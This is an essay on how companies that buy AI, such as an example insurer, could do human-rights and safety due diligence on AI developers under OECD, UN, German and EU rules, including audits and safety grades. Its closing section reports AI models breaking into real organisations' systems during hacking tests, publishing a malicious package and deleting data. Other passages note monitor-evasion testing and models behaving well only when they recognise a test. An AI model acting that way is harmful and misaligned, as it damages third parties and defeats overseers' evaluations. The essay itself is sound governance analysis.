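The most familiar objection, that money is fungible, is weaker than it looks. A developer pools its income, so nobody can show whether the insurer's fee paid for training a new model or for the electricity that processed its claims. In 2017 a group of large banks made a similar argument, that a general loan to a company put them further from any harm than a loan for a specific project. John Ruggie, who had drafted the Guiding Principles, disagreed in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* (2017). He argued that if a bank gave a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses, without investigating thoroughly and setting strict conditions, it would be contributing to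 any harm, even if nobody had tied the money to a particular prison.

A subscription differs from a loan, however. The loan is the bank's own product, so the link can run from that product to the harm. The insurer's product is insurance, and it pays the developer for a service. Buying things could count as part of the insurer's "operations", but if every payment linked a customer to whatever the seller did with the money, the shoe brand would be linked to the T-shirt factory because its orders help keep the supplier in business, a result the negotiators rejected.

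Each customer also provides only a small share of a developer's revenue. One insurer's fee makes no noticeable difference to what a developer trains, so it is not a "substantial" contribution by the OECD's standard. The Guiding Principles do not state such a threshold, but OHCHR reaches nearly the same result, because conduct with a trivial effect does not make harm more likely. Customers together do make a large difference, but under the present standards that does not make each small payment substantial. A company that supplied a large part of a developer's revenue could not argue that its contribution was too small to count.

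A small share doesn't rule out a direct link, because a link doesn't depend on causality. Weak influence limits what the buyer can do, but it doesn't break the link either. To deny a link, the insurer has to argue that the danger comes from a product it hasn't bought. The developer's next model plays no part in the insurer's claims service, just as the T-shirts play no part in the shoe brand's shoes, so the insurer has no product linked to that model yet. But developers replace their models often. The insurer may well be using the new one within a year, and from then on it would be linked to harm done in making it.

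This objection does not settle the case of the model that the insurer already uses. If that model escaped the developer's control during testing, the harm would have arisen in making the product the insurer relies on, much as child labour arises in mining cobalt for a battery, so the insurer would be directly linked to it. The same may be true if thieves copied the model because the developer stored it carelessly, although what they did with it afterwards would raise the same difficulty as the weapon. On this reading, a buyer should examine how the developer builds and guards the models it buys, but not the developer's whole research programme. This reading plausibly extends the standards, but no official body has endorsed it.

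**How minerals differ**

With Rubaya's coltan, the payment to M23, an armed group, was itself the wrong. Buyers further down the supply chain cover M23's "taxes" in the price they pay for the metal. Nobody has to predict what M23 will do, because it is already fighting a war. Paying an AI developer is lawful and usually does some good, and whether it leads to disaster depends on decisions the developer has yet to make.

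A closer parallel to the funding argument would be a phone maker that buys clean tin from a trader, who then spends the profit on a new mine in a war zone. The phone maker's money helped open that mine, but under the shoe brand rule the company has no link to the mine until its phones contain tin from it.

Even a buyer of tainted minerals usually counts as linked to the harm rather than contributing to it. The OECD reached that conclusion about the manufacturer in its cobalt example, although some of the manufacturer's money presumably ends up with the mine. Treating an AI subscriber as a contributor would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than a distant buyer of child-mined cobalt, for a harm that is much less certain. People may still think it wrong to pay for a dangerous race and choose their suppliers accordingly, but they would have to defend that view on moral grounds, with little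 support from OECD or United Nations guidance.

### Would the German and EU laws cover AI purchases?

Both laws probably cover the purchase of an AI service, but neither clearly covers the risk of catastrophe.

Under the German act, an AI subscription is arguably part of the supply chain, just as office supplies are. The insurer could object that the model is not "necessary", since its staff can read letters themselves, but a factory could say something similar about many of its machines.

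How the insurer buys the model matters more. If it has a contract with the developer, the developer is a direct supplier and belongs in the yearly risk analysis. If it gets the same model through a cloud company, the cloud company is the direct supplier and the developer is an indirect one. The insurer then must act on risks at the developer only when it has substantiated knowledge of a possible violation. The labelling firm is an indirect supplier in both cases.

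The European Union's directive counts partners' design and development work as part of a company's "chain of activities". Developing an AI model that handles an insurer's claims easily fits this description, whether the insurer buys the model from the developer or through someone else.

For banks and insurers, the directive excludes from the chain the clients who receive their financial services. The 2024 version provided for a review that might have extended the duties to financial services and investment, but the 2026 amendments deleted it, according to CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD*. The directive would therefore cover an insurer's purchase of a developer's model, but probably not its investment in the developer's shares. This is a problem for the argument from funding, because a shareholder who buys newly issued shares funds the next model much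 more directly than a subscriber does.

Both laws also tie the supply chain to the company's own products and services, so on the most natural reading they don't cover the training of a model that the insurer doesn't use. A further obstacle is that the directive's preamble treats a company as jointly causing harm if the company substantially facilitates or encourages a partner's harmful conduct, but excludes minor or trivial contributions, as the OECD does.

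**Which rights are at stake**

Even when a purchase falls within the supply chain, the two laws may not cover every resulting harm, because they protect only certain rights. Discrimination against policyholders is the clearest case under the voluntary standards, but it is uncertain whether these laws cover it. Both laws list discrimination in employment but not discrimination against customers, so a victim would have to rely on more general provisions.

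The data labellers are better protected, especially by the EU directive, whose list includes safe and healthy working conditions as defined by an international covenant. The German act's rule on workplace safety refers to the law of the place where people work. If that country does little to protect labellers' mental health, as in the OECD's scenario, an employer might satisfy the rule by following local law.

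Of the rights the directive lists, the right to life is the most obviously relevant to catastrophic risk. The directive's entry for it refers to Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, holds that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. If judges applied the same idea to companies, a developer that recklessly exposed people to a deadly model might be endangering a listed right before any disaster happened. But the directive requires an "abuse" of the right, and its example is security guards killing someone because the company failed to instruct or control them, which is very different from a risky training run.

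The German act is harder to apply. It draws its protected rights from the same covenant, among others, but none of its eleven specific prohibitions forbids endangering life in general. A claim about catastrophe would probably have to rely on the twelfth, a general prohibition that covers only obviously unlawful conduct. Training a powerful model is not unlawful in itself, so the claim would be stronger if the developer had breached a legal safety duty, such as the EU AI Act's requirement to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The violation must also be sufficiently probable, which is hard to establish for severe but unlikely harm.

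No court has decided whether an AI subscription belongs to a company's supply chain under either law, whether a customer's payments can make it jointly responsible for a developer's conduct, or whether the right to life covers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Since the directive does not bind companies yet, any early answers would have to come from Germany. A case about data labellers is likely to come first, since they are identifiable people who can describe injuries they have already suffered.

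## What a due diligence duty would ask of a company that buys AI

No law yet specifies how a company should check an AI supplier, but two voluntary official texts provide most of an outline. The OECD's February 2026 guidance includes advice for users of AI, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote its 2025 report for states and businesses that acquire AI without developing it. Both deal mostly with how a buyer uses AI, and neither tells a buyer such as an insurer to ask whether its supplier could lose control of a model or let thieves copy it. However, the OECD's list of what to ask a supplier is general enough to cover such questions.

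### What the OECD asks of users

The OECD puts companies that use AI in their operations, products or services in Group 3. Its advice for these users is short, and most of its practical examples are for developers, who belong to Group 2. A user should first find out where it uses AI, from recruitment to customer service, and which companies developed those systems. It should also gather information about the risks of each use, such as whom the system affects and where its data came from. It can then decide which uses need a closer look. Where the risk is low, the company may not need to do anything more.

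The next stage concerns the supplier. If the company's checks flag a developer as high-risk, the OECD recommends contacting the developer directly and asking for six items of information:

1. its commitments to national or international standards on responsible AI;
2. the significant risks and harms it has identified;
3. its criteria for deciding which of them to address first;
4. what it has done or plans to do about them, with a timetable if possible;
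5. how it tracks whether these measures work;
6. any remedy it has provided or helped to provide.

If a developer refuses to answer or gives too little detail, the buyer can consult academic studies, reports by campaign groups, services that rate AI safety, or assessments shared among companies in its industry. Meanwhile, the buyer should keep asking the developer.

The OECD doesn't explain what should lead a user to flag a developer. Its closest advice is for developers that have too many AI systems to examine each one in depth. They can fill in a short questionnaire for every new system and escalate any that show signs of high risk. A buyer could easily use the same method, though the OECD didn't write it for buyers. A buyer that modifies a model for its own purposes may fall into Group 2, which has a much longer list of things to do.

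### What the United Nations asks of buyers

The Working Group drew on written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, campaign groups and academics. It recommends that buyers commit to human rights at the highest level of the company, identify the AI systems they use and carry out due diligence on them. When they invite bids, they should require suppliers to respect human rights, do their own due diligence and report openly on possible harm. Buyers, particularly those in high-risk sectors, should have a board-level body to oversee AI. They should also give people a way to complain, and combine their influence with that of other companies that buy from the same developers.

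On some points the Working Group is more demanding than the OECD. It expects buyers to keep assessing how human rights figure in the developer's design and development of a system. It also wants transparency about algorithms to take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high, whereas the OECD advises companies to pay sufficient attention to commercial confidentiality. And it recommends that businesses request consent from the people who will interact with an AI system before deploying it, which few insurers could easily do for every policyholder.

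The Working Group specifically mentions insurers, whose systems for assessing whether someone is insurable often learn from historical data that contain past discrimination or barely represent some groups. Its suggestions include an ethics committee, decisions customers can understand, and a way for customers to ask for a human review. It also describes a buyer trying to pass on the blame. Spain's football league, facing a fine for allegedly introducing biometric identification in stadiums without first assessing the effect on data protection, replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

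The Working Group concentrates on narrow AI, so its advice fits a fraud detector better than a frontier model, which one customer may use to read claims letters and another to write software. Its examples mainly concern discrimination, privacy and working conditions.

OHCHR, the UN human rights office, presented its own report at the same 2025 session of the Human Rights Council. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* summarises it as practical advice on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies, especially their work on AI. The report therefore covers developers, whom the Working Group largely left out. OHCHR followed it in June 2026 with a study of states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, that study recommends that states influence companies through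 regulation, supervision and incentives. For private buyers, the study is mainly a sign of what governments may later require.

### The dispute over naming risks

A company that follows the OECD's steps has to decide for itself which dangers to look for. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, called this "a serious gap". It wanted the guidance to list the ways AI can harm human rights, workers, the environment and competition, with examples of each. It still finds the guidance useful, because the six steps include consulting the people affected and providing remedies, which many AI laws and standards neglect. TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD, dismissed the text in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* as "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

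The OECD replies, in effect, that a list would go out of date. It describes its approach as "risk-agnostic" so that the guidance can "remain evergreen" as views about AI risks change, and it expects later research to fill in the details. It also announced an online tool for 2026, with updates on new frameworks and examples of use.

This is a fair reason for keeping a list out of the main text, but the OECD could have published one separately and revised it every year. The guidance already contains a short list of high-risk uses taken from other frameworks, including credit scoring, recruitment and help with biological or nuclear weapons. Every entry is something a user does with AI. The OECD mentions model theft and misuse inside the developer's company only in its advice to developers, where an insurer has little reason to look. The lack of a list therefore matters most for risks from development.

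### An insurer draws up its policy and inventory

Suppose a European insurer with 12,000 employees and a turnover of €4 billion pays one frontier developer €10 million a year, and uses the developer's models to summarise claims letters, suggest which claims to refuse, write advertisements and help its programmers. The insurer is large enough to fall under the amended EU directive from July 2029, and the German act already applies if at least 1,000 of its employees work in Germany.

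The insurer's board approves a policy on AI, and the chief executive signs it. The Guiding Principles call for approval at the most senior level, and the OECD recommends that the board be accountable for responsible conduct on AI and that senior managers oversee the due diligence. The insurer assigns that oversight to its chief risk officer rather than the purchasing department, which has an interest in closing the deal. As the OECD suggests, the policy defines low, medium and high risk and sets the level at which a closer investigation begins.

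The insurer adds two promises that no official text requires or recommends. It will examine both how its suppliers develop their models and how it uses them, and it will not press a developer to release a model early. The second promise adapts the OECD's advice that companies check whether their purchasing practices make it harder for suppliers to behave responsibly.

The inventory lists 40 uses of AI, six of which depend on the developer's models. The insurer rates advertisements as low risk and takes no further action on them. It rates the system that suggests refusals as high risk, because a mistake could leave someone without money after a fire or an illness. These steps follow the official advice to users.

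Due diligence also covers the insurer's own conduct. The OECD suggests that users test AI systems independently where they can. The insurer runs the model on 10,000 old claims that experienced staff have already decided, and counts how often it refuses valid ones. If the rate were 2% for most claimants but 5% for those who wrote in imperfect German, the insurer would have to fix the system or stop using it for refusals. It also consults the staff who handle claims, tells customers when AI has influenced a decision, and lets them ask for a person to review it. If it discovers that it has wrongly refused claims, it reopens and pays them.

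### The questions for the developer

Under the OECD's guidance, the insurer needs to question the developer only if its checks have flagged the developer as high-risk. Using the model to refuse claims would probably be enough to raise that flag. An insurer that used the same model only for advertisements would not have to question the developer, even though the danger from the developer's work would be the same. The insurer in this example therefore treats every frontier developer as high-risk, whatever it buys from them. This extrapolates from the OECD's principle that severity, as well as likelihood, can make a risk significant.

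The questionnaire has two questions for each of the OECD's six items, one about use and one about development. The questions about use apply the guidance more or less as the OECD intended, while those about development are extrapolated from it.

| OECD item | Risk from use | Risk from development |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Which standards on discrimination and data protection does this model meet? | Which safety commitments have you made, and do they cover models that only your own staff use? |
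| Risks found | How do the model's errors vary with a person's name or language? | Which dangerous capabilities did you test for, and what did you find? |
| Priorities | How do you decide which faults to correct first? | Who can stop the training or release of a model, and on what grounds? |
| Action | What have you changed to reduce errors in decisions about people? | How do you protect your models from theft, and when do you add further safeguards? |
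| Tracking | How will you tell us if the model's performance changes? | Who outside the company checks that the safeguards work? |
| Remedy | Will you help us to find claims that a fault in the model affected? | What have you done for data labellers whose work harmed them? |

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The insurer should read this policy first and ask only about what it leaves out.

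Several questions in the third column are about whether the developer follows advice that the OECD has already given it. The new idea is that a customer should ask about this. The OECD recommends that developers secure their models' weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a model) and set up a programme to detect insider threats. It also suggests that developers consider a smaller or weaker model if they are unsure whether they can safely train one at the planned scale.

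Developers also have some practice answering such questions. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire that grew out of G7 talks, asks them whether they have defined capability thresholds that trigger stronger safety measures. Its examples of such capabilities include help with weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. If a developer has completed this form, the insurer can start from its answers. Checking whether they are true is harder, and the insurer can seldom do it alone.

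### Scoring the answers and telling the board

No official text tells a buyer how to score the answers, so this method is extrapolation too. A UK government self-assessment for companies that use AI offers a simple model. One of its questions is whether a company has clear definitions of fairness for its systems, with the possible answers "yes, for all", "yes, for some" and "not for any". The insurer could likewise give two points if the developer backs up its answer for every model the insurer uses, one if it does so for some, and none otherwise. With six questions, the maximum is 12 points for use and another 12 for development.

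The two totals should stay separate, because a good score for use doesn't show how the developer guards its models. If a developer scores 11 out of 12 for use and 5 out of 12 for development, the combined score is 67%, which looks respectable even though the development score is only 42%. The OECD warns about a similar problem. It expects developers to show that they are monitoring both the likely but mild risks of a system and the unlikely but very severe ones.

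A score of this kind measures what the developer can show, not the chance of a disaster. A developer with dangerous models and a large policy team might score better than a small company that has a harmless model but has never written anything down. The insurer may also be tempted to have an AI model read the answers, possibly one made by the developer being scored. The Working Group accepts that AI can give companies a starting point for due diligence, but insists that they can't outsource their responsibility.

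The OECD and the United Nations both want boards to be involved but do not specify what should reach them. The insurer's policy could require the chief risk officer to inform the board within 30 days if:

- tests show that the claims system treats one group markedly worse than others;
- the developer scores less than half the points for either kind of risk;
- it gets no points for its tests of dangerous capabilities or its protection against theft;
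- it has a serious safety incident, or weakens its safety framework.

Because it scored 5 for development, this developer would be referred to the board. The directors might renew the contract for a year on condition that the developer answers the remaining questions, or ask for a plan to reduce the insurer's dependence on the developer. They should record their reasons so a later board can see whether the developer has improved or the insurer has merely got used to the problem.

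### What the insurer publishes

The OECD recommends that companies publish their policies, the significant risks they have found, how they ranked those risks, what they did about them and whether it worked. The insurer can do this without anyone's permission for risks that come from how it uses AI. It could report that it rated five of its 40 uses as high-risk, describe the test on old claims and give the error rates for each group.

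For risk from development, the insurer goes further than official advice by naming the developer, publishing both scores and listing the questions the developer would not answer. If it published only its procedure, its customers would be as uninformed as most readers of conflict minerals reports.

The developer may object that some answers are confidential, and it will sometimes be right, since a detailed account of its defences would help thieves. The OECD suggests that such a supplier share the information under a non-disclosure agreement or with a trusted industry body. The insurer could then publish the score without the evidence behind it. A contract that barred it from publishing even the score would go well beyond protecting secrets, so the insurer should settle its right to publish the score before it signs.

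### When a new model arrives

Supply-chain laws are designed for suppliers that change fairly slowly. An AI developer could replace its main model many times in the five years that the amended EU directive allows between regular reviews. The German act's yearly analysis suits AI better. The Working Group advises buyers to reassess the effects on human rights when they introduce a new AI system or their circumstances change.

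The insurer runs the same 10,000 claims again before it switches to a new model, because a model that is better on average may still be worse for one group of claimants. The test takes time, so the insurer's contract should require the developer to give notice, say 60 days, before withdrawing the old model.

The insurer also sends the six development questions again, though this step is an extrapolation. The new model may handle claims exactly as the old one did and yet be the first that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The test on old claims would not reveal this change, so the insurer would have to ask what the developer found in its safety tests and which safeguards it added as a result.

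### What the law already requires of buyers

The law firm Freshfields points out that the EU AI Act, the EU directive and national supply chain laws all impose binding due diligence duties that apply to certain AI risks. Only the AI Act was written specifically for AI. Under the Act, a company that uses AI in its work is a "deployer", a category the OECD considers close to its own Group 3.

The act as adopted in 2024 required deployers, from February 2025, to make sure their staff understood AI well enough for their jobs. It also banned some uses. Most of a deployer's other duties concern "high-risk" systems. A deployer of such a system must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of overseeing the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must disclose its use of the system to workers and to people the system helps make decisions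 about. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system.

These rules cover only part of the insurer's business. The act's high-risk list includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and an insurer that uses AI for this must carry out the assessment of fundamental rights. The list doesn't mention handling claims, so a system that suggests refusing someone's claim may fall outside the strictest rules, even though a system that sets the same person's premium is subject to them.

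Under the 2024 text, these high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. An insurer has to check whether the delay became law, and in what form, before relying on either date.

The AI Act addresses risks from developing AI, but it places the duties on developers. Since August 2025, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A deployer doesn't have to find out whether its supplier complies. Companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model have a right to complain to the EU's AI Office, and this is the nearest thing the Act has to a role for customers. An insurer that had built such a system could complain, but it isn't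 obliged to.

US federal purchasing rules bind government agencies, not private companies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI. The first requires agencies to test systems before using them for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about benefits, and to assess their effects, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. The second, on purchasing, directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training public models on government data without consent. A third memorandum, in December 2025, added contract terms requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

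These memoranda require a federal agency to ask whether a chatbot is accurate and what happens to the data staff type into it, but not whether the developer can safely train its next model. The federal government is a far larger customer than any insurer, so it would have more influence if it did ask about this.

### Smaller buyers

The insurer can afford its programme because the contract is large. Staffing it with two full-time employees at €100,000 each would cost 2% of the yearly fee. A broker with ten employees might pay the same developer €5,000 a year. Spending two days on a questionnaire, at €300 a day, would cost the broker 12% of that fee, and the developer would probably not reply.

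Neither text exempts small companies. The Working Group notes that they often adopt AI to save money, without safeguards or staff who understand the technology. But the OECD expects a company's effort to be proportionate to its size, its involvement in the harm and the harm's severity. It also takes into account the company's leverage and technical ability, and describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Small companies can pool their resources, and larger ones should help them.

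These factors affect the two kinds of risk differently. A recruitment agency with five employees can do serious harm through its own use of AI, because it may reject thousands of applicants and nobody else can check how it uses the system. It may run a simpler test than the insurer, but it can't skip the test. Harm from development could be extremely severe, but the agency has almost no part in it, has no influence over the developer, and would be asking the same questions as every other customer.

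One shared set of answers would serve all of these customers better. The Working Group observes that many businesses get their AI from the same developers and can learn from one another's information. The OECD suggests that suppliers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build, may be control points like the smelters in the mineral trade. Buyers could check whether these suppliers do their own due diligence instead of examining every other company in the chain. The shared answers could follow the mineral trade's standard reporting template. The broker could then spend an hour a year reading them, and use them when deciding whether to renew its subscription.

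## How a buyer could check an AI developer's safety

A developer's answers to the insurer's questionnaire are its own description of itself. The insurer can check them against what developers publish, what new laws require them to disclose, a public set of grades, and reviews by outsiders who have worked inside the companies. A buyer can learn a fair amount from these sources about how a developer goes about its work, but much less about how likely that work is to end in catastrophe. There is also no agreement on how high a risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

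### Why developers resemble smelters

Like smelters, frontier developers are few and supply a vast number of companies. The OECD treats this as one sign of a control point, and it names foundation models as possible control points. Another sign is that regulators or auditors already examine such companies or soon will. If a control point does its own due diligence, the OECD thinks this provides "some comfort" that someone has dealt with the risks.

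AI developers are easier to identify than smelters. The insurer usually knows whose model it is paying for, whereas a phone maker has to send questionnaires to learn who refined its tantalum.

But a smelter stands between the buyer and the mine, and its auditor checks whether it has kept out ore from bad sources. The OECD's reasoning fits a developer's dealings with suppliers such as data-labelling firms. For catastrophic risk, the developer is more like the mine, because the danger arises in its own offices and data centres. The buyer therefore needs to know how the developer itself behaves. AI developers also have no equivalent of the smelters' shared audit standard or the public list of smelters that meet it.

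### What developers publish about themselves

A developer's safety framework is the easiest evidence to get, and the insurer can check in minutes whether one exists. In February 2025, METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed developers that had one, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Some developers still have none. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urges Mistral in France and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai to publish a full framework. A framework only shows what a developer has promised, so the insurer needs other evidence to see whether the developer kept the promise.

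A buyer can find some evidence of a developer's safety in its system cards, which developers publish with new models to report their test results. A system card may cover whether the model can help with biological weapons, how well it can hack, and whether it tends to deceive its testers. The developer chooses most of the tests and writes up the results.

Developers also publish a system card only when they release the model, so the insurer will find none for an unreleased model. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before release, because the developer's staff may already be using it and thieves may want it.

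### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outsiders took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models in internal use. A buyer can read the published documents but not the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, which the law exempts from public records requests.

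SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This may be the most useful part for buyers, since it gives a developer's published claims some of the legal weight of a phone maker's Form SD. A developer can still remove trade secrets and details that would weaken its security if published, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so it could exclude a very capable model that took less to train.

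New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. President Trump has pressed for federal rules that would override state AI laws, so a buyer should confirm that both laws still stand before relying on them.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories assess the systemic risks of their most capable models, normally with outside evaluators. They send the full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused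 to sign.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known comparison of AI developers' safety about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from company documents, published test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Grades follow the American university scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The table shows the overall grades and those for four of the six domains.

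| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
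| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, and its safety research. It is the domain closest to catastrophic risk, and no company scored higher than a D+.

The written comments may help a buyer more than the grades. One of the insurer's questions was who can stop a model's release, and the panel's recommendations partly answer it for two developers. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

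The grades also show how little a signature proves. Mistral signed the EU code and came last, while Meta refused and came fourth.

Much of the evidence was already public, and the panel did not inspect any company's systems. The evidence also ended at 3 June 2026, so the grades leave out the break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs, and suggests using them to compare vendors' governance. One indicator reflects the institute's own views, because it is based on whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. A buyer who disagrees with that campaign may want to discount the indicator.

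### Outside audits

A few outsiders have seen more than the panel did. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It also tried to get past the systems both companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on this at Anthropic, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both attempts revealed new vulnerabilities. This kind of test is about as close as AI gets to a pass-or-fail inspection, because the tester either gets past the monitor or doesn't.

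METR's list of updates for 2026 contains no comparable review of Google DeepMind or Meta, although METR has worked with both on pilot risk assessments. A customer of either company therefore has less evidence to judge it by. Developers also decide which auditors get access. An auditor that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

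Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants to turn such occasional reviews into a regular system. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage (2026) and 47 co-authors propose giving auditors secure access to non-public information so they can verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They want audits to cover the whole organisation, including unreleased models, protection against theft, and how the company makes safety decisions. This would suit a buyer worried about the risks of AI development, since much of that risk is unrelated to the model it bought.

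*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor with little access could give only limited assurance, while the highest level would be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries that distrust each other. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A stated level would be an improvement for buyers, who at present often can't tell whether "independently audited" means that somebody spent a week reading documents or half a year inside the company.

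Auditors would still need standards to audit against, but *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on AVERI's launch, notes that none exist for the safety and security of AI. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only when the software detected an emissions test. A developer could prepare for an audit in the same way, and a model might behave well only when it recognises a test.

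No one has to commission these audits yet. The Decoder reports the hope that business customers and insurers will start requiring them. Smelter audits were based on the same theory.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how much a buyer would learn if a developer let auditors in. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup bears on catastrophic risk because stronger models might arrive faster than the developer can test and secure them.

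METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

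METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the scores are analysed, and is 1.4 times if models from other developers are included. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

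Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason because a race between developers is part of the danger. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The insurer can therefore read the conclusion and see how much evidence is missing, but it has to trust METR's assessment of that evidence.

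A phone maker does not see a smelter's purchase records either, but the smelter's auditor checks those records against a published standard. METR had to judge evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations, and another careful auditor might have judged it differently.

METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report was still useful. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a companion paper, describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. But Anthropic added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two, so a buyer who read only the public report would have been more certain than Anthropic was that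 it hadn't.

Outside reviewers can also find that a developer's argument is weak. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. An insurer that awarded points just for publishing a risk assessment would have given Anthropic full credit despite this weakness.

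### Break-ins that the developer's own tests missed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's fuller account in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. In all four, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access to the real internet.

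In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

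No customer could have discovered any of this, because the tests took place inside the developer's own programme and one of the four models was an internal research model that nobody outside could buy. Anthropic itself found the first three cases only by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed the fourth case, which dated from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, then scanned some 481 million more records without finding anything as serious.

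The episode also shows a limit of system cards, since an insurer could have read the whole card and still not known about misalignment this severe. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, but it admits that its checks before release "did not warn us" of the severe form. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. When it later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful step about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

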